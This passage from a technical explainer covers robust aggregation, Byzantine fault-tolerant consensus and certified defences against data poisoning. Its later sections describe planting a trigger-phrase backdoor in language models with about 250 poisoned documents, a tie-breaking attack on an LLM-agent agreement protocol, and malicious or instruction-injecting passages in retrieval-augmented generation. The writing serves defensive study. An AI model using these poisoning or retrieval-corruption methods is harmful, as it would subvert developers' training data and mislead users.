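- ε√log(1/ε) for bell-shaped data with a known covariance matrix (scaled so that the variance is 1 in every direction), given about d/ε² reports.

The bound for bounded variance is as good as the best one for single scores. The bound for bell-shaped data is slightly worse than the median's for single scores. However, Diakonikolas and Kane report that, when the adversary can replace reports, a broad class of algorithms would take impractically long to improve on the filter's bound.

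These guarantees hold only with many reports. With 100 coordinates and 10% corruption, the formulas give 1,000 reports for bounded variance and 10,000 for bell-shaped data, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Five scanners are far too few to estimate how seven scores normally vary together. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) includes a filter that uses a table comparing the reports with one another when there are fewer reports than coordinates. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) adapts the method to measure error over only a few coordinates at a time.

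### What the filter has to know

The designer must also know roughly how much honest reports vary and have an upper limit on the share of false reports. Choudhary and colleagues point out that with no limit on the honest variance, a few false reports can make the original average impossible to recover. Setting the variance threshold too low makes the filter discard honest reports, while setting it too high gives the attacker more room to distort the average.

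That room can be large. Choudhary and colleagues cite thresholds of about 4.5 and 9 times the honest variance. With a threshold of 9 and 10% corruption, an attacker could place his reports 9.5 units out along the diagonal without triggering the filter. He would move the average by 0.95, almost as far as if there were no filter. But 0.95 is also about the most he could move it this way with 10,000 coordinates, where the coordinate-wise median could be off by 14, so the filter's advantage is largest for long vectors.

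Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the original filter algorithm often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too conservative. After tuning the thresholds, they tested the filter on artificial data with hundreds of coordinates. The errors of earlier methods grew with the number of coordinates, while the filter's error was almost indistinguishable from ordinary sampling noise. They also tried the filter on genetic data from Europeans, which form a rough map of Europe when plotted along their two main directions of variation. A few corrupted samples ruined the map, and the filter restored it.

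Most filters also assume that ε is well below one half. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, give an algorithm whose error from corruption is proportional to

σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)),

the best possible for bounded variance right up to ε = ½. The better of the two earlier filters they compare has a bound proportional to σ√ε/(1 − 2ε). At 45% corruption these come to 2.1σ and 6.7σ, ignoring constants. The new algorithm is efficient in theory, since its running time grows only as a power of the number of reports. But it relies on sum-of-squares optimisation, and Choudhary and colleagues could not run an earlier method of that type in reasonable time with more than ten coordinates.

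### When every report is partly false

Some rules pick one report to trust instead of averaging. The best known is Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced for machine learning in 2017. For each report, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and it returns the report with the smallest total. The rule relies on honest reports clustering together. The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so it covers a panel of five only if at most one member is false. Krum's worst-case error grows with √d.

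Krum can also fail when different reports are false in different coordinates. Xie and colleagues prove that any rule that always outputs one of the reports can then be wrong by an unlimited amount, because every report may contain a false value.

For example, suppose five scanners examine a harmless update, and each reports 1.0 on a different aspect and 0.1 on the other six. Krum returns the scores of one scanner, including its false 1.0, so a repository that then applied MAX would block the update. The coordinate-wise medians are all 0.1, so the update would go through.

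The geometric median fails here too. If five vectors each have 1,000 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere, their geometric median is 200 in each of those five coordinates, the same as their mean. The filter's guarantee holds only if most reports are entirely honest, so it doesn't apply either. Coordinate-wise rules are weaker against a group of false reports all shifted in the same direction, but they are safer when an attacker can alter individual numbers.

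Xie and colleagues tested this in a second paper, *Phocas* (2018), by training a network to recognise handwritten digits using gradients from 20 machines. In each of the first 1,000 coordinates, they flipped some bits in one of the 20 values, which left every machine's gradient partly false. Krum failed, but the coordinate-wise trimmed mean worked, and so did Phocas, which averages the values closest to the trimmed mean in each coordinate. In another test, they replaced six whole gradients with enormous vectors pointing the wrong way. Krum and Phocas worked against that attack, but the trimmed mean led to a bad model, even though it is a coordinate-wise rule like Phocas.

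### Strong proofs and practical shortcuts

Modern models have so many coordinates that the filter's main step, finding the direction of greatest variance, takes too much time and memory. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 coordinates. The time for an exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, d, so a million coordinates would take nearly five years, and training needs an answer in every round. Storing the covariance matrix for a million coordinates would take memory for a trillion entries. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, reduced the memory to nearly d numbers, but their method needs about d²/ε reports instead of d/ε.

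Practical versions have therefore cut each vector into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates and filtered each block separately. The filter limits the error in each block, but an attacker can reach that limit in every block at once. Errors combine across blocks as they do across coordinates, so the total grows with the square root of the number of blocks, and longer vectors again have larger errors, which the filter was supposed to prevent. A vector with 320,000 coordinates has 320 blocks, so its total error can be about 18 times the limit for one block.

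Choudhary and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness and tested it in federated learning with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The false updates kept the variance of each block below the threshold, so the filter removed none of them.

| Image collection | Coordinates per update | Accuracy lost if the attacker sees every update | Accuracy lost if he sees only his own |
|---|---|---|---|
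| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 320,000 | 87 points | 86 points |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 320,000 | 70 points | 65 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.7 million | 62 points | 26 points |

The new attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%, worse than guessing randomly among ten digits. Earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5% under the same conditions. The new attack still lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74 points when only 5% of participants were malicious. Choudhary and colleagues did not design it to be stealthy, and they say a defence made specifically for it could detect it.

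They also argue that the heavy computation in strong aggregation is unavoidable, because a faster method would give a faster way to find the direction of greatest variance in some difficult datasets. This computation seems less of an obstacle when there are few participants. They mention approximate methods that take about n²d steps for n participants and d coordinates. With 100 participants and a million coordinates, that is 10¹⁰ steps, compared with 10¹⁸ for the exact calculation.

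Faster aggregators have since appeared. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents one with a strong error bound and a running time nearly proportional to the size of the data. In its experiments, the method stopped many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when nobody was attacking. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses RandEigen, a fast aggregator that also doesn't require the honest variance to be known in advance. If these results hold up, block-by-block filtering will no longer be necessary, and the attack on it will matter mainly for older systems.

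### When honest sources differ

A faster filter still can't distinguish a group of honest but unusual reports from a group of dishonest ones. If a tenth of a large panel of scanners run the code and detect harm that the others miss, their high scores create excess variance in one direction, just as a group of false reports would, and the filter may remove those high scores first.

Participants in federated learning often have very different data, as when hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so honest gradients can point in different directions. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that Krum may then alternate between honest subgroups, or choose a false update that lies between them. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), severe differences can look like an attack and seriously harm the model even when every participant is honest.

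One partial remedy is to mix the reports before aggregating them. Bucketing averages small random groups, while nearest-neighbour mixing averages each report with the ones most similar to it. Both make honest reports more alike, but *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that mixing adds computation and can lower the breakdown point. For example, if 5 of 20 reports are false and the server buckets them in pairs, the false reports can spoil 5 of the 10 averages, raising the corrupted share from 25% to 50%.

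Repeated decisions make the problem worse. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains that an attacker can send changes small enough to pass for honest variation in every round, and over many rounds these add up and can make training fail. The usual defence is for each participant to send a running average of its recent gradients. This reduces the random variation among honest updates, which makes false ones harder to hide, but it doesn't remove the variation caused by lasting differences between the participants' data.

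*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the updates against outside evidence. The server keeps a small set of trusted examples and gives more weight to updates that improve the model's performance on them. This can work with only one honest participant, because the server relies on the trusted examples rather than on an honest majority. But those examples have to resemble the participants' data, and the error bound still includes a term for how much honest participants differ. Molodtsov and colleagues regard that term as unavoidable when some participants are malicious.

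## Reaching agreement without a trusted collector

Every rule so far relies on one honest server to collect the reports, so everyone who acts on the result uses the same data. Without such a server, a corrupted participant can send different reports to different recipients.

Suppose three mirrors of the repository, A, B and C, each run a scanner on an update and send the score to the other two. Each mirror blocks the update if the median of the three scores is at least 0.5. A's honest score is 0.4 and B's is 0.6. C is corrupted and reports 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B. A gets a median of 0.4 and publishes the update, while B gets 0.6 and blocks it. A and B both used the median correctly, and only one of the three scores each used was false, but they now offer different software.

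### Why three participants are too few

A and B can try to fix this by comparing what C told them. But if B tells A that C sent a score of 0.9, and A received 0.1 from C, A cannot tell whether C sent two different scores or B is misquoting C.

Lamport and colleagues show that no exchange of unsigned messages can solve this. When one participant sends a value to the others, they require that:

- all honest recipients use the same value, and
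- if the sender is honest, they use the value it sent.

If C is honest and B is misquoting it, the second condition requires A to use 0.1. If C is the liar, A may see the same messages, so A must use 0.1 then too. By the same reasoning, B must use 0.9, whatever A tells it. So when C is the liar, the two honest mirrors use different values, which breaks the first condition. More messages don't help as long as the liar keeps its story consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer to an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

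The result for larger groups follows from the result for three. Suppose a procedure let six participants agree when two of them were corrupted. Three computers could then run it, each simulating two participants. One corrupted computer would control only two of the six, which the procedure can tolerate, so the three computers could agree with one of them corrupted. That is impossible, so the procedure can't exist. The same argument rules out any procedure for 3f participants with f corrupted, and the minimum number of participants is 3f + 1.

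Accepting approximate agreement doesn't lower this number. Lamport and colleagues imagine a commander who names one o'clock to signal an attack and two o'clock to signal a retreat. If two honest lieutenants could always settle on times within ten minutes of each other, a lieutenant with a time near one o'clock would attack and one with a time near two would retreat. One with a time in between would ask the other what he had decided. They could then agree exactly on whether to attack, which three generals can't do.

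### What a fourth participant and signatures change

With a fourth mirror, D, one round of forwarding is enough. C sends its score to A, B and D, each of them forwards what it received to the other two, and each takes the median of the three versions it has. If C is honest and D lies, A has C's true score twice and D's false version once, so the median is the true score. If C is the liar and sends 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the other three are honest and forward these numbers accurately, so all three use 0.5 and agree, even though that number may be meaningless. The mirrors repeat the procedure for each of the four scores, and the honest ones end up with identical lists and can apply any rule to them.

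The number of messages needed rises quickly with the number of liars. Withstanding f liars takes f + 1 rounds of messages, and the lieutenants have to forward what they heard about what others heard. Sharing one score takes 9 messages among four participants when one is a liar, and 156 among seven when two are.

Signatures let participants detect when someone has sent them different scores. If C signs its scores, B can show A the signed 0.9 and A can show B the signed 0.1. Only C could have signed both, so A and B can replace its score with a default they chose in advance. With signatures that nobody can forge, Lamport and colleagues' procedure works for any number of participants and any number of liars.

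But a participant can still tell everyone the same lie, and the median of the agreed scores is safe only if most of them are honest. The mirrors therefore need 2f + 1 participants, the same number a trusted collector needs, because the collector also takes the median of a single list of reports.

This use of signatures also requires messages to arrive on time. In practice, a mirror needs a time limit to determine when it has received every message. On the internet, it may be unable to distinguish an honest participant whose messages are late from a corrupted one that sends nothing.

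### Quorums for a slow network

If f of the n participants may never answer, nobody can safely wait for more than n − f answers. The f missing participants may be honest but slow, in which case f of the answers that did arrive may have come from corrupted participants. The other n − 2f answers, which are honest, must outnumber those f, so n must be greater than 3f. Castro and Liskov (1999) use this argument in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* to show that 3f + 1 is again the minimum number of participants, even though their participants authenticate their messages.

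With 3f + 1 participants, a decision counts once a quorum of 2f + 1 has voted for it.

| Participants | Corrupted, at most | Quorum | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Honest participants in the overlap, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 | 1 |
| 3f + 1 | f | 2f + 1 | f + 1 | 1 |

An honest participant votes only once on each question, so two conflicting decisions can't both get a quorum. At least 2f + 1 participants are honest, so they can form a quorum without the corrupted ones.

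A quorum of 2f + 1 is the right size only when n = 3f + 1. With five participants and one corrupted, two groups of three may have only the corrupted participant in common, which can vote both ways, so the quorum must be four. In general, it must be at least (n + f + 1)/2.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, keeps several copies of a service identical by making them carry out the same requests in the same order. Order matters for the repository because if one request publishes an update and another cancels the key its maintainer signed it with, a mirror that cancels the key first will reject the update. The copies also have to be deterministic, so that the same requests in the same order always produce the same result.

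One mirror acts as the primary, which proposes the order, and the others are backups. With four mirrors, of which one may be corrupted, a request goes through these steps:

1. **Request.** A client, such as the maintainer's computer, sends a request to the primary.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a number, say 58, and sends this assignment to the backups. A backup accepts it only if it has not already accepted a different request as number 58 from this primary.
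3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts tells all the other mirrors. A mirror has "prepared" the request once it has the primary's assignment and matching messages from two backups (2f in general), which together make a quorum of three.
4. **Commit.** Each mirror that has prepared the request tells all the others. Once a mirror has three such messages (2f + 1), which can include its own, it carries out the request as soon as it has finished all lower-numbered ones.
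5. **Reply.** The mirrors send their results to the client, which accepts a result when two of them match (f + 1), since at least one of those must be honest.

After the prepare phase, no other request can be prepared as number 58 under the same primary, because the two quorums would share an honest mirror, and an honest mirror would not accept both. The commit phase protects the decision if the primary is replaced. Without it, a mirror might carry out request 58 when no other mirror had evidence that a quorum had accepted it, and the next primary might assign the number to a different request.

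Backups replace a primary that seems to have failed. A backup that has waited too long for a request stops taking part in the normal protocol and calls for the next mirror in a fixed order to take over. The new primary must collect these calls from a quorum, each with proof of what its sender has prepared. If any honest mirror has carried out request 58, at least f + 1 honest mirrors had prepared it. Any quorum includes at least one of them, so the calls include proof of the request, and the new primary must keep the request's number. The backups check that it does by repeating its calculation.

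These rules provide **safety**, meaning that honest mirrors never make conflicting decisions, however long messages take. Castro and Liskov criticise earlier systems that relied on timing for safety, because an attacker could get honest machines expelled as faulty by slowing them down, which is usually easier than taking them over.

**Liveness** means that the mirrors eventually reach a decision, and it does depend on timing. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that when messages can take arbitrarily long, no protocol can guarantee both that it finishes and that participants agree exactly if even one of them may crash. PBFT therefore guarantees progress only if delays don't keep growing faster than its time limits, which double after each failed change of primary. A corrupted mirror can't force a change on its own unless it is the primary, and at most f primaries in a row can be corrupted.

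An attacker who floods the network can therefore delay a decision but can't make the mirrors reach different decisions. A delay would help a saboteur who wants to hold up a security fix, but not a thief who needs his own update published. In a self-driving car, a late decision could be as bad as a wrong one.

The protocol was fast enough for ordinary use. Castro and Liskov built a file system on it that ran 3% slower than a standard one without copies. The software they tested could not yet replace a failed primary, so the result covers only normal operation. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) reported results from 2% faster to 24% slower than standard file systems, using four and seven copies. Much of the speed came from authenticating most messages with shared secret keys, which took about 10 microseconds per message, compared with 43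 milliseconds for a digital signature. The later version also restarts and repairs each copy regularly, so the limit of f faulty copies applies to a short period, possibly a few minutes, rather than the system's whole lifetime.

### Agreeing on a number approximately

Participants who only need similar numbers can use a simpler method. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986), each participant sends its current value to all the others, drops the f lowest and f highest values it receives, and averages some of the rest, or all of them when f = 1. Everyone then repeats this with their new value.

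Suppose three honest mirrors have scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and D sends each of them a different lie.

| Mirror | Scores received | After trimming | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.3) | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B (0.5) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C (0.7) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.60 |

The gap between the highest and lowest honest scores has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2. Dolev and colleagues prove that each round at least halves this gap when n is at least 3f + 1 and messages arrive on time. The new scores also stay within the honest range, as with any trimmed mean that drops f scores from each end. If scores run from 0 to 1, seven rounds bring all the honest mirrors to within 0.01 of one another. Extra honest participants speed this up, so that with ten participants and one liar, each round divides the gap by at least eight.

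If messages may be late, each participant can wait for only n − f values, so two honest participants may hear from different groups. Dolev and colleagues' method then needs 5f + 1 participants. Abraham, Amit and Dolev later reduced the requirement to 3f + 1 with a more complicated method.

Approximate agreement works well for clocks and sensor readings, where a small difference does little harm. It doesn't guarantee that everyone reaches the same yes-or-no decision. Two mirrors with final scores of 0.496 and 0.504 agree to within 0.01, but one publishes the update and the other blocks it.

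### Stricter limits for vectors

When each report is a list of numbers, participants could agree on each number separately, but the combined list may not make sense. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give an example with four participants, one of them corrupted. The three honest ones each assign probabilities to the same three possibilities:

(2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3).

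Agreeing on one number at a time could produce (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each number is within the range of the honest participants' values, but the three probabilities add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

Vaidya and Garg therefore require the result to be a weighted average of the honest vectors, which mathematicians describe as lying in their convex hull. For vectors of d numbers, they prove that exact agreement with timely messages needs at least

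max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1)

participants, and that approximate agreement with unlimited delays needs (d + 2)f + 1. They also give procedures that work with exactly these numbers. *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus* (2016) credits Mendes and Herlihy, who studied the same problem, with the second bound as well. For the repository's seven aspects and one corrupted participant, the bounds are 9 and 10. With two corrupted participants, they are 17 and 19.

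The number of participants has to grow with d because any one of them might be corrupted, so the result must be a weighted average of the others' vectors, whichever participant is left out. If three participants each hold two numbers, their vectors can form a triangle. Leaving out one corner restricts the result to the opposite side, and no point lies on all three sides. In d dimensions, d + 1 points can create the same problem.

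Most of these extra participants are needed only to satisfy the weighted-average condition. The first step of Vaidya and Garg's exact procedure gives all the honest participants the same list of vectors, and it requires only 3f + 1 participants. A repository that compares each aspect with its own threshold could stop after that step and take the median for each aspect.

Agreement on vectors can also hide a warning from the MAX rule. Suppose the numbers in the example were harm scores on three aspects. Each honest mirror would block the update by itself, because its highest score is 2/3. The agreed vector has a highest score of only 1/6, so the update would go through. The weighted-average condition doesn't prevent this, since it allows (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the mirrors instead applied MAX first and then agreed on a decision, they would block the update. Blocking is better if each high score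 is a real finding that the other scanners missed, but worse if each is a mistake.

### Agreeing on something false

The two conditions set by Lamport and colleagues concern only what the sender sent, which may be false. The researchers point out that a faulty input device can supply meaningless values, and that their procedures ensure only that every processor uses the same values. A missile defence system therefore needs several radars as well as several computers, and the computers must agree on what each radar reported.

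Suppose four mirrors run PBFT correctly but rely on one scanner, and the thief has disguised his code so that the scanner gives it a score of 0.1. All four mirrors receive and agree on this score, then publish the password stealer. No mirror is corrupted, so the attack stays within the protocol's limit of f corrupted mirrors. The repository needs a separate limit for false scores from its scanners. With five scanners, the mirrors could first agree on all five scores and then take the median, which would withstand one corrupted mirror and two false scores at the same time.

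PBFT has a similar weakness when the copies need a value from outside, such as the current time. Castro and Liskov note that a corrupted primary could send the same wrong time to every backup. For services where this matters, they have the primary collect signed proposals from 2f + 1 copies, and each copy takes the median of them. But if all the honest copies got their time from the same wrong clock, the median would still be wrong.

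*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* proposes using these protocols to make AI systems safer. At least 3f + 1 AI modules, preferably of different designs, would receive the same input, and the system would act only on an output that a quorum accepted. According to the paper, this assures "agreement on a correct outcome" as long as most of the modules are correct.

Agreement alone would require more than a simple majority of correct modules. Four out of seven is a majority, but PBFT with seven participants can tolerate only two faults, so five must be correct. For the agreed action to be right, the correct modules must also be able to work out the right answer from the evidence they receive. If an attacker has tampered with the shared input, every module can follow the protocol and still agree on the wrong action. Using modules with different designs helps only if enough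 of them reach the right answer despite the tampering to win the vote.

In the proposal's driving example, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so the car keeps going. The votes would be the same if the object really were a person whom only one module could detect. PBFT can treat disagreement as a sign of a fault because its copies are deterministic, so working copies all give the same answer. But modules with different designs and sensors can disagree even when they all work properly. The proposal also suggests that a supervisor could restart or replace modules that often disagree with the rest, but this might remove the one that detects what the others miss.

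The proposal also allows too small a quorum. For five modules with one faulty, it suggests acting after "at least 3 (or 4)" have approved. Three is unsafe because the faulty module could approve "brake" with two of the others and "continue" with the remaining two, giving both actions three approvals.

The protocols could still give such a system more limited protection by preventing a hijacked module from issuing a dangerous command by itself or causing the brakes and the steering to act on different decisions.

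### When honest answers are worded differently

These protocols count matching votes, and two votes match only if every character is identical. Language models that reach the same conclusion from the same evidence usually word it differently. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) tests whether a protocol can count answers as matching when they mean the same thing.

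Each agent in the system gives a verdict on a claim, such as "support" or "insufficient", along with its reasons. The protocol converts each answer into an embedding and looks for a group of at least 2f + 1 answers that have the same verdict and whose embeddings all lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of one member's embedding. If it finds one, it combines the group's embeddings and rounds the result so that honest agents can all sign the same value. Otherwise, it can certify the verdict without the reasons or abandon the round.

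The honest answers were too varied for this. A tenth of them were at least 0.99 radians from the honest centre, well outside the permitted angle. Xu and Ounis also created attacks that kept the honest verdict but corrupted the reasoning. These had median distances of 0.58 to 0.85 radians, and 90% of the more evasive ones fell within the permitted angle. When they set the embedding filter to reject 5% of honest answers, it caught at most 8% of the attacks. A simpler rule that compared the wording caught 38% to 80%.

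Requiring a stricter answer format reduced the spread of honest answers by a factor of twenty, while the attacks stayed as far from them as before, so the filter could separate the two. The answer format therefore mattered more than the agreement protocol. A repository that uses language models as scanners should probably have them fill in fixed fields instead of writing free-form explanations.

Agreement on meaning also didn't make the verdicts safer. Xu and Ounis prove that whenever enough answers match in meaning to guarantee the verdict, a plain vote on the verdicts has a large enough margin to guarantee it too. In their tests, both methods reached a decision on exactly the same tasks. They decided 72% of tasks when the corrupted agents answered without seeing the honest answers, and 64% when the corrupted agents could read the honest answers first.

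Xu and Ounis also found a way to attack their own protocol. Suppose eight honest agents vote 5 to 3 for "insufficient" and two corrupted agents vote "support". The published rules resolved the 5–5 tie in favour of "support". If the five answers on that side were similar enough, they met the quorum of 2f + 1 = 5, and the protocol certified the verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Two groups of five among ten agents need not overlap, so opposite verdicts can each have a quorum. Xu and Ounis fixed the problem by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote. With this change, the share of tasks the protocol decided fell by at most two percentage points.

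The recorded meaning may still be useful to auditors who can't see the original answers. Comparison with the record ranked a faithful summary of an answer above one with altered content 74% of the time, while an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint did no better than chance. But Xu and Ounis found that the protocol offers no defence against poisoned evidence. If the documents that all the agents read are false, the agents can agree on a wrong verdict for the same wrong reasons.

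## Separating the evidence and voting, with a proven bound

Xu and Ounis's agents could agree on a wrong verdict because they all read the same documents. A system can avoid this by giving each agent different documents and then taking a vote. If ten agents each read a separate group of documents, a single false document reaches only one agent and can change only one vote. The winner's lead gives a certified bound, a proof that changing up to a stated number of inputs could not have altered this particular decision.

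### What one corrupted group can do

Suppose the repository wants to know whether the person who now controls a package's account is its real maintainer. It has 20 documents, such as forum posts, security notices and old messages. It splits them into ten pairs and asks a language model the same question about each pair separately. Seven answers are "impostor", two are "genuine" and one is "can't tell".

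An attacker who controls one pair can take a vote away from "impostor" and give it to "genuine", which narrows the gap by two. He can't do more than that, whatever he writes, because the model never sees his text while it reads the other pairs. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, then f corrupted groups leave the winner with at least a − f and the runner-up with at most b + f. The winner stays ahead if

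a − b > 2f.

The gap here is five, so the decision is safe against two corrupted pairs, which could reduce the vote to 5–4, still "impostor". Three could turn it into 4–5. Even a unanimous vote of ten is safe against only four, since five would produce a tie.

As with a panel's scores, the bound also holds for an attack that has already happened, as long as it corrupted no more than f groups.

The repository usually assigns each document to a group by a hash, a number computed from the document's content alone. Adding or removing a document then affects only one group. Altering a document can affect two, because the new version may belong in a different group. If the repository instead paired documents in order of arrival, one new document at the front would shift all the others and change every pair.

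### Origins in training data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed this method to protect image classifiers from poisoned training data. They used the sum of an image's pixel values to assign it to one of k groups, trained a separate classifier on each group and let the classifiers vote. The last column of the table shows how many training images an attacker could add or remove with the vote still guaranteed to be correct for at least half of the test images.

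| Training images | Groups | One classifier's accuracy | Vote's accuracy | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 digits) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

With 3,000 groups, each MNIST classifier learned from about 20 digits and was wrong half the time, yet the vote was right 93% of the time. The vote worked because digits are easy to learn and the classifiers' mistakes were spread over several wrong answers. On the harder photographs, more groups made the classifiers so weak that both the accuracy and the proven limit fell.

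The limits are much higher if the attacker can change only the labels, because every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be kept separate. With 1,000 groups, this version withstood 392 false labels on CIFAR-10 and was 89% accurate. So a system should separate only the evidence that an attacker could change, and let every group use the rest.

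Several later methods improved the bound. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training example in several classifiers, with a fixed assignment that limits how many classifiers one example can affect. Run-off Election adds a second round of voting, and Temporal Aggregation groups data by when it was collected. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that there may be little room for further improvement. If its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

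Training many classifiers does not have to take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million small images and made each network narrower as the number of groups grew. Training 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one. Classification was slower because every network has to process every new image. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 to 119 seconds instead of about 14.

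### Why a share of the data can mislead

Levine and Feizi state their bound as a number of examples, while many other guarantees in this field limit the contamination fraction ε. For large language models, a limit on the fraction can give a false sense of security.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the rest, all among the smaller models, on about 10 or 40. The largest models were therefore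 trained on far more clean text than the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

A hundred poisoned documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. For the 600-million-parameter models trained on the standard amount of text, they made up 0.0035%, about 20 times as much.

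Suppose a developer promises to keep poisoned text below 0.001% of the training data. At about 1,680 tokens per document, this allows around 70 poisoned documents for the smallest model, fewer than the number that failed in the study. For the largest model, it allows about 1,550, six times the roughly 250 that the attack needs. A fixed percentage allows more poisoned documents as the training data grows, but the number the attack needs stays about the same.

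Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German and fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In its summary of the study, Anthropic limits the claim to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, so more complicated backdoors may need more documents.

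Partition voting could not realistically guarantee protection against this attack. To withstand 250 added documents, the winner would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models. Splitting the largest model's 260 billion training tokens among them would give each about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The proof assumes that one bad document is enough to control a model. If the 250 documents were spread across hundreds of models, most would get one or none, which might not be enough to plant the backdoor in any of them. The real protection could therefore be better than the proof guarantees, but nobody seems to have tested this.

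### RobustRAG

Separating the evidence takes much less computation when it is in the prompt instead of the training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model looks up documents relevant to a question and answers from them. A typical system puts about ten retrieved passages into one prompt, so one malicious passage can affect how the model processes the others. Even one false text in a database of millions can be among the ten retrieved if the attacker writes it to match the question.

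Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defence called RobustRAG. It divides the passages into groups, usually of one passage each, and asks the model to answer from each group separately or say "I don't know". For multiple-choice questions, it simply takes a vote. (Xiang and colleagues require a lead of more than f, not 2f, because they leave out the honest votes that the attacker has displaced before they measure the lead.)

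A simple vote doesn't work for free-form answers, because "Ana Ruiz" and "The maintainer is Ana Ruiz" would count as different answers. RobustRAG has two methods for handling this.

**Keyword aggregation** works on the finished answers:

1. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword once per answer however often it appears.
2. Keep the keywords that appear in at least min(αn, β) answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α = 0.2 and β = 3.
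3. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords, without any of the passages, and ask for a final answer.

If all ten passages give an answer, a keyword has to appear in two of them, so one false passage can't introduce a name by itself. But if only five give an answer, the threshold falls to one, and one false passage is enough to introduce a name.

To prove a bound, Xiang and colleagues sort the keywords from the clean passages into three kinds. Some appear often enough that they will always be kept, and others appear too rarely to be kept even if the attacker's passages repeat them. The attacker can only affect whether the keywords in between are kept. Xiang and colleagues generate an answer for every combination of these and take the worst one as the guarantee. If there are more than about 15 such keywords, they count the question as unprotected.

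**Decoding aggregation** combines the evidence while the model writes. For each passage, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and RobustRAG adds up these probabilities across the passages. If the top token leads the second by more than a threshold η, RobustRAG uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents. A probability is between 0 and 1, so one malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

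For example, suppose η is 4 and one passage is malicious. If the top token leads by more than 5 among the clean passages, RobustRAG will always choose it. If the lead is between 3 and 5, the attacker can influence whether RobustRAG chooses that token or the one the model predicts without documents, but can't make it choose any other. If the lead is smaller than 3, RobustRAG always ignores the documents. A high η therefore protects the answer partly by making RobustRAG ignore the documents more often.

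Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of several question-answering datasets. Each question came with ten passages from Google Search, one of them malicious. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on short-answer news questions from RealtimeQA. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| Method | Correct without attack | Proven correct under any attack | Correct under injected instructions | Correct under a false passage |
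|---|---|---|---|---|
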